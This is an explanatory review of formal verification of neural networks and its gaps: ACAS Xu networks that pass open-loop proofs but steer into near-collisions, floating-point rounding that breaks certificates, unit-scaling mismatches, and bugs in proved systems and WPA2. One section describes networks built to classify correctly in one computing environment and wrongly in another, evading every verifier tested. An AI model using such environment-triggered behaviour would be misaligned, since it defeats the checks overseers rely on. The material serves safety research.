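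*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends using language models to help draft specifications, but not treating them as an authority on whether a specification is right. This advice may become harder to follow as proofs take less human work. Formalizing a rule by hand makes people read it closely, which is how Merigoux and colleagues found the error in the French benefits calculator. If a model formalizes the rule instead, a bank or benefits office may get its proof without anyone there having read the rule closely enough to notice if the formula is wrong.

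## Why could a collision-avoidance network pass its checks and still fly into danger?

Specification gaps can come from bad translation, but they can also arise when experts write the formulas themselves. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can specify exact properties in those terms. The 45 neural networks that imitate it passed most of their checks in 2017. But Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed that the same networks could steer one aircraft into the path of another.

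### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu calculated in advance how good each advisory would be in each situation, balancing the risk of a collision against the disruption of unnecessary alerts. They stored the results in a large table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list the seven quantities that describe a situation. They are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction in which it lies, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination, the table scores five advisories:

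- **Clear of conflict:** no turn is necessary.
- **Weak left** and **weak right:** turn at 1.5 degrees per second.
- **Strong left** and **strong right:** turn at 3 degrees per second.

With 120 million combinations, the table holds 600 million scores and takes up more than 2 gigabytes. Julian and colleagues estimated that the table would have to be under about 120 megabytes to suit the older computers already certified for aircraft. They trained a neural network to approximate the scores. It needed 2.4 megabytes and picked the same advisory as the table in 98% of the table's states, but it ran 50 times more slowly.

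They therefore replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation ends. The system runs one of the 45 each second. If both aircraft stay at the same altitude, that time is always zero and the system uses only five of the networks.

### What the 2017 checks covered

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks.

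| | Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn | 42 | Proved |
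| 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead and moving away more slowly, the network commands a turn | 42 | Proved |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
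| 8 | If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |
| 9 | A nearby intruder brings a "strong left" even if the last advisory was "weak right" | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | For a distant intruder, in a different network from property 6, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

The failures of property 2 turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so after one turn they may keep advising turns even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues concluded that the property was too strict. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, since the network's advisory differed from the table's, and the team planned to retrain the network.

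Verifiers have become much faster since then, but Ladner and colleagues list the same ten properties for the 2026 competition.

### Why a turn does not rule out a collision

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning they concern one run of the model. Property 3, which from its wording seems to be about avoiding a collision, shows how little such a property can establish. Its formula applies only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, the aircraft carrying the system (the drone) flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 960 or more. They approach each other at a speed of at least about 1,940 feet per second, so they pass in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the drone only about 22 feet sideways.

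A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If the aircraft in property 3 are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision will follow whatever the network advises. The proof that the network satisfies the property is correct, but the property applies too late to prevent the near-collision.

Property 4 leaves more time, because the drone is catching up with a slower aircraft. But the formula applies only if both aircraft have exactly the same heading, and after one second of turning they no longer do. The network could then turn the drone straight back without violating the property. The formula also accepts a turn in either direction, even the wrong one.

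Avoiding a collision is a closed-loop property, which concerns the model acting repeatedly on a changing world. Let sₜ be the positions, headings and speeds of both aircraft at second t, and aₜ the advisory. If N stands for the networks and F for the laws of motion, then

aₜ = N(sₜ, aₜ₋₁) and sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ)

and the property to prove is:

for all starting states s₀ and all t, sₜ is not a near-collision

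None of the ten properties contains F. A verifier could therefore prove all of them without any information about how an aircraft moves.

### Working backwards from a near-collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove the closed-loop property for the networks' whole operational domain, with drone speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from zero to 1,200. They favoured the networks by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the drone followed every advisory instantly and exactly, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. If the networks still failed, sensor noise or a slow response could not be the reason.

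The researchers started from near-collisions and worked backwards, because following every possible encounter forwards would have meant tracking a vast number of harmless ones. They also rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. All states that round to the same values then get the same advisory, and a program can find that advisory by running the network once, without a solver.

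1. Divide all possible near-collisions into small groups. The first attempt had 1,267,200.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if a particular advisory was in force.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states and keep only the ones for which they would have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat this one second at a time. If no earlier states remain, these near-collisions cannot happen in the rounded system. If the path reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), where every encounter begins, the rounded system is unsafe.
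5. Replay the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If they avoid the near-collision, make the rounding finer and try again.

Bak and Tran proved that this process must end with either a safety proof for the rounded system or a failure of the original one. They began by rounding positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. Even with such coarse rounding, the search usually took less than a minute to find a near-collision that also occurred with the original networks.

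### How the networks failed

The most worrying failure was a tail chase at constant altitude. The intruder approached from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the drone flew at 114. The starting positions and speeds imply that, if the drone had flown straight on, the intruder would have passed about 4,300 feet to its right. For the first few seconds the advisory was "clear of conflict". Then, with the intruder still 54,500 feet away, the network advised a weak right turn, and it kept advising right turns for almost a minute. These turns took the drone into the intruder's path, and the aircraft came within 254 feet of each other.

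In another encounter, the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range and every second after that. The drone, flying at 140 feet per second, turned right until it was directly in front of the intruder and heading in almost the same direction. The intruder, flying at 1,113 feet per second, caught up and came within 309 feet. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this case by letting the turn start earlier. A property requiring a turn whenever an intruder was in range would have held throughout the encounter.

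A third failure probably comes from how the system represents angles. It measures the intruder's direction as an angle from the drone's nose, between −π and π, so both −π and π mean "directly behind". If an intruder behind the drone drifts slightly from one side to the other, its direction hardly changes, but the measured angle jumps from −π to π. In one 159-second encounter, this jump happened a few seconds before the near-collision, and the advisory switched from weak left to strong right at that moment. Bak and Tran call the jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

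A proof of local robustness would probably not expose this fault, because it covers inputs that are numerically close, and −π and π are numerically far apart even though they describe the same direction.

### What random simulations found

Developers had tested the networks in millions of simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran checked whether simulation could have found the same failures. Under the same favourable assumptions, they ran 1.5 million encounters with random starting positions, headings and speeds. They repeated this 100 times for level flight and 100 times for encounters in which the aircraft's vertical separation was shrinking.

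| | Level flight | Changing altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average near-collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest drone in any simulated near-collision (feet per second) | 452 | 343 |
| Fastest drone in a near-collision reported from the backward search | 882 | 964 |

An average of 0.07 per batch means seven near-collisions in 150 million encounters, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. An engineer who ran one batch of 1.5 million would probably have seen no failure with changing altitude.

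Most of the failures found in the simulations involved a fast intruder and a slow drone. In the level-flight cases, the intruder's average speed was 998 feet per second and the drone's was 133. (The paper's text swaps the two speeds, but its figures are clear.) No intruder in these cases flew slower than 928 feet per second, whereas the intruder in the failure with the jumping angle flew at only 390, or about 266 miles per hour.

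### What Bak and Tran could prove

Since slow drones were the main problem, Bak and Tran tried again with drone speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, rounding positions to 250 feet and speeds to 50 feet per second. They proved this rounded system safe in about 32 minutes, covering 3.7 million cases. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a case where the original networks failed. The drone was flying at 964 feet per second, and the aircraft came within 498.5 feet of each other, 1.5 feet inside the limit.

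The proof covers an unusually fast drone, because 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner cruises. It also applies only to aircraft with the rounding installed. Adding it would be practical because rounding takes almost no memory, and Bak and Tran think it could make certification easier.

A more technical weakness is that Bak and Tran checked the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,000 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could miss a near-collision that happened between two checks. They note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. This weakness doesn't invalidate the failures they found, which were near-collisions at the moments they checked.

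These failures are limited evidence because the networks were an early prototype and all the encounters were simulated. In several encounters, the intruder flew at close to the speed of sound, which the declared domain allows but few aircraft do. Bak and Tran did not model all of the full ACAS Xu design. Julian and colleagues explain that the full design averages the scores over several possible aircraft positions, to allow for sensor error, and adjusts those scores during flight. Bak and Tran report no runs of the original table on the same encounters, so the failures may come from the table instead of the compression.

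The designers of ACAS Xu aimed to lower the average risk of collision, not to prevent every one, and by that measure the networks did well. In 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, Julian and colleagues found a near-collision probability of 0.01451% for their final networks and 0.01472% for the table. But a system that prevents 100 near-collisions and causes five also lowers the average risk. Bak and Tran warn that the measure can hide collisions that would not have happened without the system, as in the tail chase.

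### Closed-loop proofs for narrower cases

Other researchers have proved closed-loop safety by restricting the encounters. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues took ten level-flight encounters with fixed speeds and let the drone's starting position vary by up to 5,000 feet to either side. Two tools proved that none of the ten could end in a near-collision, one in about three minutes per encounter and the other in about 39 hours. One of the ten was a tail chase, with the intruder at 900 feet per second and the drone at 463. The proof for that encounter covers only those speeds, so it is compatible with Bak and Tran's tail chase, where the speeds were 1,100 and 114. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues state that their cases do not cover every encounter.

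In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved similar but simpler networks safe, given limits on how the aircraft could move. When they relaxed those limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe. Their horizontal analysis also fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, and it took 227 hours of processor time, according to Bak and Tran. Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same speeds in about a minute, but the earlier method can also allow for sensor errors and delayed responses.

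Open-loop properties can guarantee closed-loop safety if someone chooses the right ones. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a set of states, here called Safe, and a list of permitted advisories for each state. Earlier researchers had proved that an aircraft in Safe that follows a permitted advisory stays in Safe and never collides. A verifier then has to prove only this:

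for all s in Safe, N(s) is a permitted advisory for s

The formula concerns one run of the network, but a network that satisfies it is guaranteed to be safe for an encounter of any length, because the earlier proof already covers the physics. The ten properties from 2017 had no such proof.

The method gave mixed results on related networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend. With the intruder in level flight, the networks were safe after two of the eight possible previous advisories, "do not climb" and "do not descend", and unsafe after the other six. In one failure, the aircraft had been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network reversed this to a descent at the same rate, and a near-collision followed six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, a further search found failures after "do not climb" and "do not descend" as well. The analysis leaves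 out "clear of conflict" advisories, so even the two safe results hold only under that restriction.

Intruders that turn are harder to avoid. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, simulated a million random level-flight encounters for each of several intruder behaviours. Near-collisions occurred in 0.0008% of encounters when the intruder flew straight and in 0.04 to 0.06% when it turned steadily. The networks may not have caused all of these, because a fast intruder can sometimes hit a slower aircraft whatever the slower one does. Sheikhi and Bak judged that the tools available in 2023 could not perform a full closed-loop analysis.

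Research in 2026 has improved the tools but has mostly tested them on systems other than collision-avoidance networks. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), Akinwande, Katz and colleagues combined forward and backward analysis and outperformed earlier methods on a set of benchmarks. They note that backward analysis has received far less attention than forward analysis, partly because earlier techniques could handle only small problems. *BernBRS* (November 2026) still calls backward analysis "notoriously difficult".

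Bak and Tran's counterexamples show that the original 45 networks are not safe across their whole domain, so engineers would have to change the networks before any tool could prove them safe. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes a way to do this for controllers with rounded inputs, using each failed closed-loop proof to work out which decisions to correct. Engineers could instead keep a lookup table on board as a fallback, similar to the approach in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, or do without networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes how to shrink the tables by storing them as linked yes-or-no questions.

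But even a network that copied the table perfectly would be only as safe as the table. ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family of systems, and *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* notes that earlier researchers had shown the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe, before anyone compressed it into a network.

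## Can a proof be right about the model and wrong about the running program?

The 2017 proofs about ACAS Xu left out how aircraft move, and most proofs about networks also leave out how computers round numbers. A verifier usually treats a network as a function of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, but a computer keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each step. The running program therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof, which is one source of the implementation gap.

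### Why the order of additions matters

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which consists of a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The format called double precision keeps 53 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion), but just above that only every second one. A computer therefore rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to show that the order of a calculation can change its result:

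2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

In the first line, rounding removes the 1 before the subtraction. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so the 1 remains. With real numbers, both lines give 1. Single precision, the usual format for networks, keeps only 24 binary digits, so the same loss happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

Each unit in a network adds up many products, and the computer rounds as it adds, so the order of addition can change the result. A GPU splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once, and it can change from one run to the next. The rounding errors are normally tiny, but they can matter near a threshold. With the bank's cutoff of 600, an applicant whose exact score is 600.00001 could be scored 599.9999 and refused.

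Rounding can also break a property that is true of the model. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), always rises with x. In single precision, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but x = 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. The result falls because the computer rounds the denominator up enough to outweigh the increase in x. A bank could therefore correctly prove that more income never lowers its model's score, while the program running that model occasionally lowers the score by a few hundred-millionths.

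### The first broken guarantees

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) was the first paper to show that floating-point errors can defeat a "verified" robustness claim. Jia and Rinard trained two image classifiers, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small photos (CIFAR-10), and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. From each dataset, they took 32 images for which MIPVerify had proved that small changes would not alter the classifier's answer.

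They then changed the brightness of each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, and searched within the permitted changes for a version that the program classified differently. They did this for five common ways of running the same network. Of the 320 combinations of image and program, 82 gave a counterexample to a property that MIPVerify had reported as proved. On CIFAR-10, the search succeeded for 6 of the 32 images with one GPU method, but for 25 with a faster method that rounds less accurately.

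The experiment used ordinary networks, but Jia and Rinard had altered the images to bring them to the very edge of what the verifier would accept. CROWN, a verifier whose looser bounds make it less precise, was harder to exploit in this way. It proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the altered ones.

### Networks built to deceive

Szász and colleagues show that accounting for its own rounding is not enough to make a verifier safe. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's output in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce.

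The sums above show the difference. Suppose a verifier calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 in that order, rounding its lower bound down and its upper bound up at every step. Both bounds are exactly 1. They contain the real-number answer, so the verifier is theoretically sound here, but they miss the 0 that a computer would get using the other order. Checking every order isn't practical, since even 20 numbers can be added one after another in more than two billion billion orders. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest or highest result is NP-hard in general.

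To test real verifiers, researchers built networks that recognise digits normally in some computing environments and give wrong answers in others, even though the inputs and weights stay the same. Two of the networks react to the precision of the arithmetic. They classify 98.11% of test images correctly in one environment and 0.11% in the other. Three more react to the order of additions. One of these switched behaviour when it processed ten images at a time instead of one.

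The researchers ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, including versions of CROWN, on 100 test images.

| What triggers the wrong answers | Triggered in the environments tested? | Configurations that detected the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest to detect | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | Yes | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | No | 0 of 10 |

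Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the third row to luck, because nothing in those verifiers guarantees that they cover other orders.

A dishonest supplier could build a network like these, but normal training would not produce one. A bank that bought a scoring network with a robustness certificate could not rule out this kind of tampering from the certificate alone. But the supplier would need to know something about the bank's computers.

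### How often ordinary networks are affected

The best evidence on ordinary networks comes from Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Murray studied a fast method that first calculates a number L, which limits how quickly the winning class can lose its lead over any other class as the input changes. It certifies an image against changes of size ε if

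lead > L × ε

If the lead is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the lead can fall by at most 1.5, which leaves a slack of 0.5. A rounding error of a millionth makes no difference for this image. It would matter only if the slack were about that small.

Murray tested three normally trained classifiers, for digits, clothing and small photos. For every test image certified at the usual ε (between 0.14 and 0.3), a search within that distance found no image that the single-precision program classified differently. False certificates occurred only for specially constructed images and values of ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to be of practical interest.

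The evidence suggests that rounding rarely invalidates a certificate for an ordinary network in single precision, although a failed search isn't a proof and other verifiers may leave less slack. As a rough illustration, if the slack in a bank's certificates were spread evenly between 0 and 1 point and rounding errors reached 0.0001 points, about one certificate in 10,000 would be at risk.

When Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, accuracy barely changed, but the search refuted 0.25% of the certificates for digits, 2.5% for clothing and 7.9% for photos. The certifier couldn't distinguish the altered networks from the normal ones because it doesn't check for rounding errors.

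Manino and colleagues took 208 properties of control and prediction networks for which real-number verifiers had found counterexamples, and ran the counterexamples on the networks' C code. The violation also occurred in the code for 206 of the properties. This is modest evidence that the model and the program usually agree, but it doesn't test whether proofs about the model also hold for the program.

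Large models are more exposed to this problem, partly because they often run at lower precision. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, gave a medical language model the same questions on a standard setup and on two GPUs. The outputs differed for 25.5% of 48,622 exam questions and 45.8% of 16,407 questions from a second collection. A different output may be just as correct as the original, and nobody had proved anything about this model, but any such proof would have needed to state which setup it covered.

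Differences can also come from converting the model to another format. *Scalpel* (2025), which tested software for running networks in cars, found that conversion to the car's format could introduce mismatched parameters. The converted model then gave inconsistent results, or a "not a number" error instead of an output. Running both versions on the same test data, as EASA suggests for aircraft, would probably catch a gross mismatch like this, but could easily miss a rounding error that affects a few inputs.

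### Fixed-point arithmetic and error bounds

One remedy is to avoid floating-point numbers. Fixed-point arithmetic stores each number as a whole number of small steps, as a bank records money in cents. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order if the total stays within the available range. Rounding then happens only at known places, such as after a multiplication, and a verifier can bound it. Szász and colleagues mention this as a route to practical soundness. The developer has to convert or retrain the network to work with coarser numbers, which may make it less accurate, and the proof has to be about the converted network. In 2020 Jia and Rinard noted that there had been much less research on training and verifying such networks than on training and verifying ordinary ones.

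A developer can also keep floating-point arithmetic and allow for its errors. It is tempting simply to verify a slightly larger ε than necessary, but Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing unless someone has shown that the extra margin covers the errors. Murray calculates the margin. If rounding can reduce the lead by at most E for any input within ε, the test becomes

lead > L × ε + E

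This test rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, but it also rejects some robust images. The table gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly and the method certified, in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran the network in double precision to measure its rounding errors, which allows a smaller E.

| Images | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measured errors |
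|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| Letters and digits, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Letters and digits, 47 classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The photos are the exception. The share certified fell by 27.2 percentage points with misclassified images included. The 62-class network has the same architecture and lost only 1.2 points by that measure, so network size is not the cause. Murray attributes the loss to the task, whose inputs are very large compared with the changes being certified.

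The loss also depends on the method. An established verifier called DeepPoly fell from 54.5% to 0.7% on the 47-class task when Murray made it allow for single-precision rounding. With 16-bit numbers, neither method could certify any images. Neither lost anything in double precision, so a developer with a small network could avoid the problem by using double precision, though this would take more memory and computing time.

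Rounding errors in the verifier itself can also produce false guarantees. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network with very small weights for which an earlier certifier rounded L down to 0. The test then becomes "lead > 0", which any winning class passes however large ε is, even though the network changes its answer whenever its input changes sign. Murray's bounds account for the certifier's rounding, and a proof assistant has checked the mathematics. But the results came from a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified, so its code may not match the mathematics. The theory also assumes standard floating-point arithmetic and doesn't yet cover some shortcuts used in specialised hardware.

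If the program always adds numbers in one known order, a verifier can follow that order exactly. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind. Such assumptions would suit an aircraft computer with fixed hardware better than a hospital service on rented GPUs, where a routine software update could change the order and require a new proof.

### Verifying the code itself

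The most direct remedy is to verify the program instead of the model. Software verifiers already do this for ordinary C code, including its floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs. Some contain a single mathematical function, and others contain a whole network with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property, and the researchers established beforehand whether it holds, mostly by construction or exhaustive testing. Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time per program.

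| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools were right about 11% of the programs, wrong about 3% and undecided about the rest. Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, which waste time but don't create false confidence. PeSCo's ten errors were more serious, because it reported unsafe programs as safe.

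The tools did best on single layers, where they were right 42% of the time. The hardest programs were 331 checks on networks from the VNN-COMP competition, with 64 to 512 units each. CBMC gave correct verdicts on 80 of these, and no other tool gave any. Network verifiers can handle the 300-unit ACAS Xu networks, but they model arithmetic with real numbers, while software verifiers have to track every rounding step. Many software verifiers also lack a precise description of library functions such as the exponential.

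Progress has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, gave 231 correct and 10 incorrect verdicts, while the 2026 version gave 114 correct and none incorrect. An earlier edition of the benchmark had exposed a bug that caused many wrong verdicts in older versions, and the developers then fixed it. For now, verifying the code is realistic for individual components and very small networks, but these tools would be little help with an image classifier.

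### Metres outside, scaled numbers inside

Even with perfect arithmetic, a proof can fail to match the program because the two use different units. Engineers write properties in metres or dollars, but networks usually train better on inputs rescaled to a standard range, such as 0 to 1. Someone has to convert the property to the same scale before a verifier can check it.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, call the lack of a practical way to connect proofs on the two sides the embedding gap. Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. A network reads the car's current and previous distance from the centre line, d₀ and d₁, and returns a change in sideways velocity, y. The rest of the safety proof needs the network to satisfy this property:

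if d₀ and d₁ are both between −3.25 and 3.25 metres, then −1.25 < y + 2d₀ − d₁ < 1.25

The program rescales distances from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1, using x = (d + 4)/8. The limits of −3.25 and 3.25 metres therefore become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Replacing each d with 8x − 4 turns the conclusion into

2.75 < y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25

An engineer reading this line would struggle to recognise a rule about staying on the road, and could easily miss a mistake. Suppose the developers retrain the network with distances from −3.5 to 3.5 metres scaled to between 0 and 1, but leave the old limits in the verifier's query. The range from 0.09375 to 0.90625 now covers only about 2.84 metres on either side of the centre. The verifier might still return a valid proof, but the proof would not cover a car 3 metres from the centre.

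Daggitt and colleagues built a tool called Vehicle that lets people write the property once, in metres, together with the scaling formula. Vehicle translates it into three forms: a penalty for training, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement for Agda, a proof assistant in which the researchers proved the rest of the system safe. The combined result is that the car never leaves the road as long as the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. Vehicle converts any counterexample back into metres. It also records a digital fingerprint of the network file, so the proof is no longer accepted if someone retrains the network.

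The example is deliberately simple, and Vehicle can handle only properties that Marabou supports. Vehicle also treats the network's arithmetic as exact, so it closes the gap caused by differing units but not the one caused by rounding.

In CAISAR, a platform by Alberti and colleagues, the user writes the scaling formula in the specification, and the platform builds a larger network that performs the scaling as its first step. A verifier can then check a property of ACAS Xu in feet and feet per second. If developers also deployed this larger network, the program and the proof would use the same scaling.

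The extra steps make verification harder. On one network for each of the ten ACAS Xu properties, the verifier PyRAT proved six properties in scaled numbers but only two in the original units, and ran out of time on the others. Another verifier, nnenum, settled all ten in scaled numbers and seven in the original units, but crashed on the other three. Marabou's Python interface reported counterexamples to four properties that hold. For one of these, Alberti and colleagues suspect rounding, because CAISAR writes its specifications in double precision while the networks use single precision.

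Alberti and colleagues say that CAISAR bridges the embedding gap, while Daggitt and colleagues say that it does not, but they seem to mean different things by the term. CAISAR translates a property from physical units into a form that a verifier can check, which is enough if the property concerns the network alone. Vehicle also passes the verified result to a proof about the car and the wind. Showing that the car stays on the road requires both steps.

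## How have systems that met their specification failed in service?

Researchers found the rounding errors from the previous section in experiments, and the near-collisions of the ACAS Xu networks in simulations. Most of the best-documented failures in service involve no machine learning.

Four of these systems had formal proofs: three research prototypes for storing data on several servers, and the handshake that protects Wi-Fi connections. The other three had no formal proofs. Authorities had certified the Airbus A320 and licensed Cruise's driverless taxis, and Australian officials had built the Robodebt scheme to their own rule. The failures of these three show what can happen when a machine follows a written rule exactly, though they are not failures of formal verification. Of all seven systems, only Cruise's taxis had a learned component.

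### Sixteen bugs in three proved systems

A distributed system spreads its work over several computers. For example, it may keep copies of the same data on several servers so that users can carry on when one crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The developers of each had proved that their code follows a protocol, a set of rules by which the servers keep their copies consistent. The proved code relies on a thin layer of unproved code, called the shim layer, to send messages and write to disk.

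| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | |
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about networks, disks and memory. Chapar is meant to guarantee that a user who can see an effect can also see its cause. Its proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. When Fonseca and colleagues duplicated one message, an old update overwrote a newer one, and a user could see a reply but not the request it answered. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash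 or hang. One of these crashes happened in code generated from Verdi's proved program. The proof did not cover memory use, and the code ran out of memory when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind.

Both specification bugs would have let a faulty program pass verification, though neither made the servers misbehave. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer recognised repeated requests, and it still passed. If a bank used the altered program, a customer whose phone resent a $100 payment could pay twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never understood the guarantee to include recognising repeated requests. The other bug was in an example application for Chapar. One check should have confirmed that a photo had arrived whenever its announcement had, but it tested for the announcement again, so it could never fail.

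The tool bugs were more dangerous in combination. IronFleet's download included incompatible libraries, which made the prover crash as soon as it started. The build tool read the first line of output, which listed no errors, and stopped before the line about the crash. Any program then passed verification, including one that asserted something false.

A more reliable proof of the same specification would have helped only with these tool bugs. To prevent the others, the developers would have had to prove more about the surrounding code or write a stronger specification. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that verifying the communication code would have prevented five of the shim-layer bugs. Their tests of the boundary between proved and unproved code detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

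The zero in the first row of the table is good evidence for verification. Such protocols are notoriously hard to program. Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bugs from one year of reports on four unverified systems, and 12 were protocol bugs. The comparison isn't fair, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users to report bugs, but the proofs seem to have worked for the part they covered.

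### The step missing from the Wi-Fi proofs

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, which in most homes is the router. In this handshake, each side confirms that the other knows the password, and both calculate a fresh key for encrypting their traffic. Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that researchers had proved that WPA2, the standard most networks then used, keeps this key secret and that its encryption protocol is secure. Apart from password guessing, nobody had found an attack on the handshake in over a decade.

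The security of the encryption depends on never using the same packet number twice with one key. WPA2 numbers each packet of data, and the key and the number together determine a string of bits, k, that hides the message m:

c = m ⊕ k

The symbol ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If two packets have the same key and number, they also have the same k, which then cancels out:

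c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

Suppose k is 0110 and the messages are 1010 and 0011. The encrypted versions are 1100 and 0101, and comparing them gives 1001. An attacker who guesses the first message, perhaps because many devices send the same opening words, can compare 1010 with 1001 and get 0011, the second message.

Vanhoef's attack forces a device to repeat its packet numbers.

1. The access point sends the third message of the handshake. The phone installs the key, starts numbering its packets and sends the fourth message.
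2. The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third one again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and restarts the numbering.
4. New packets now have the same numbers as old ones, and the attacker can start to decrypt them.

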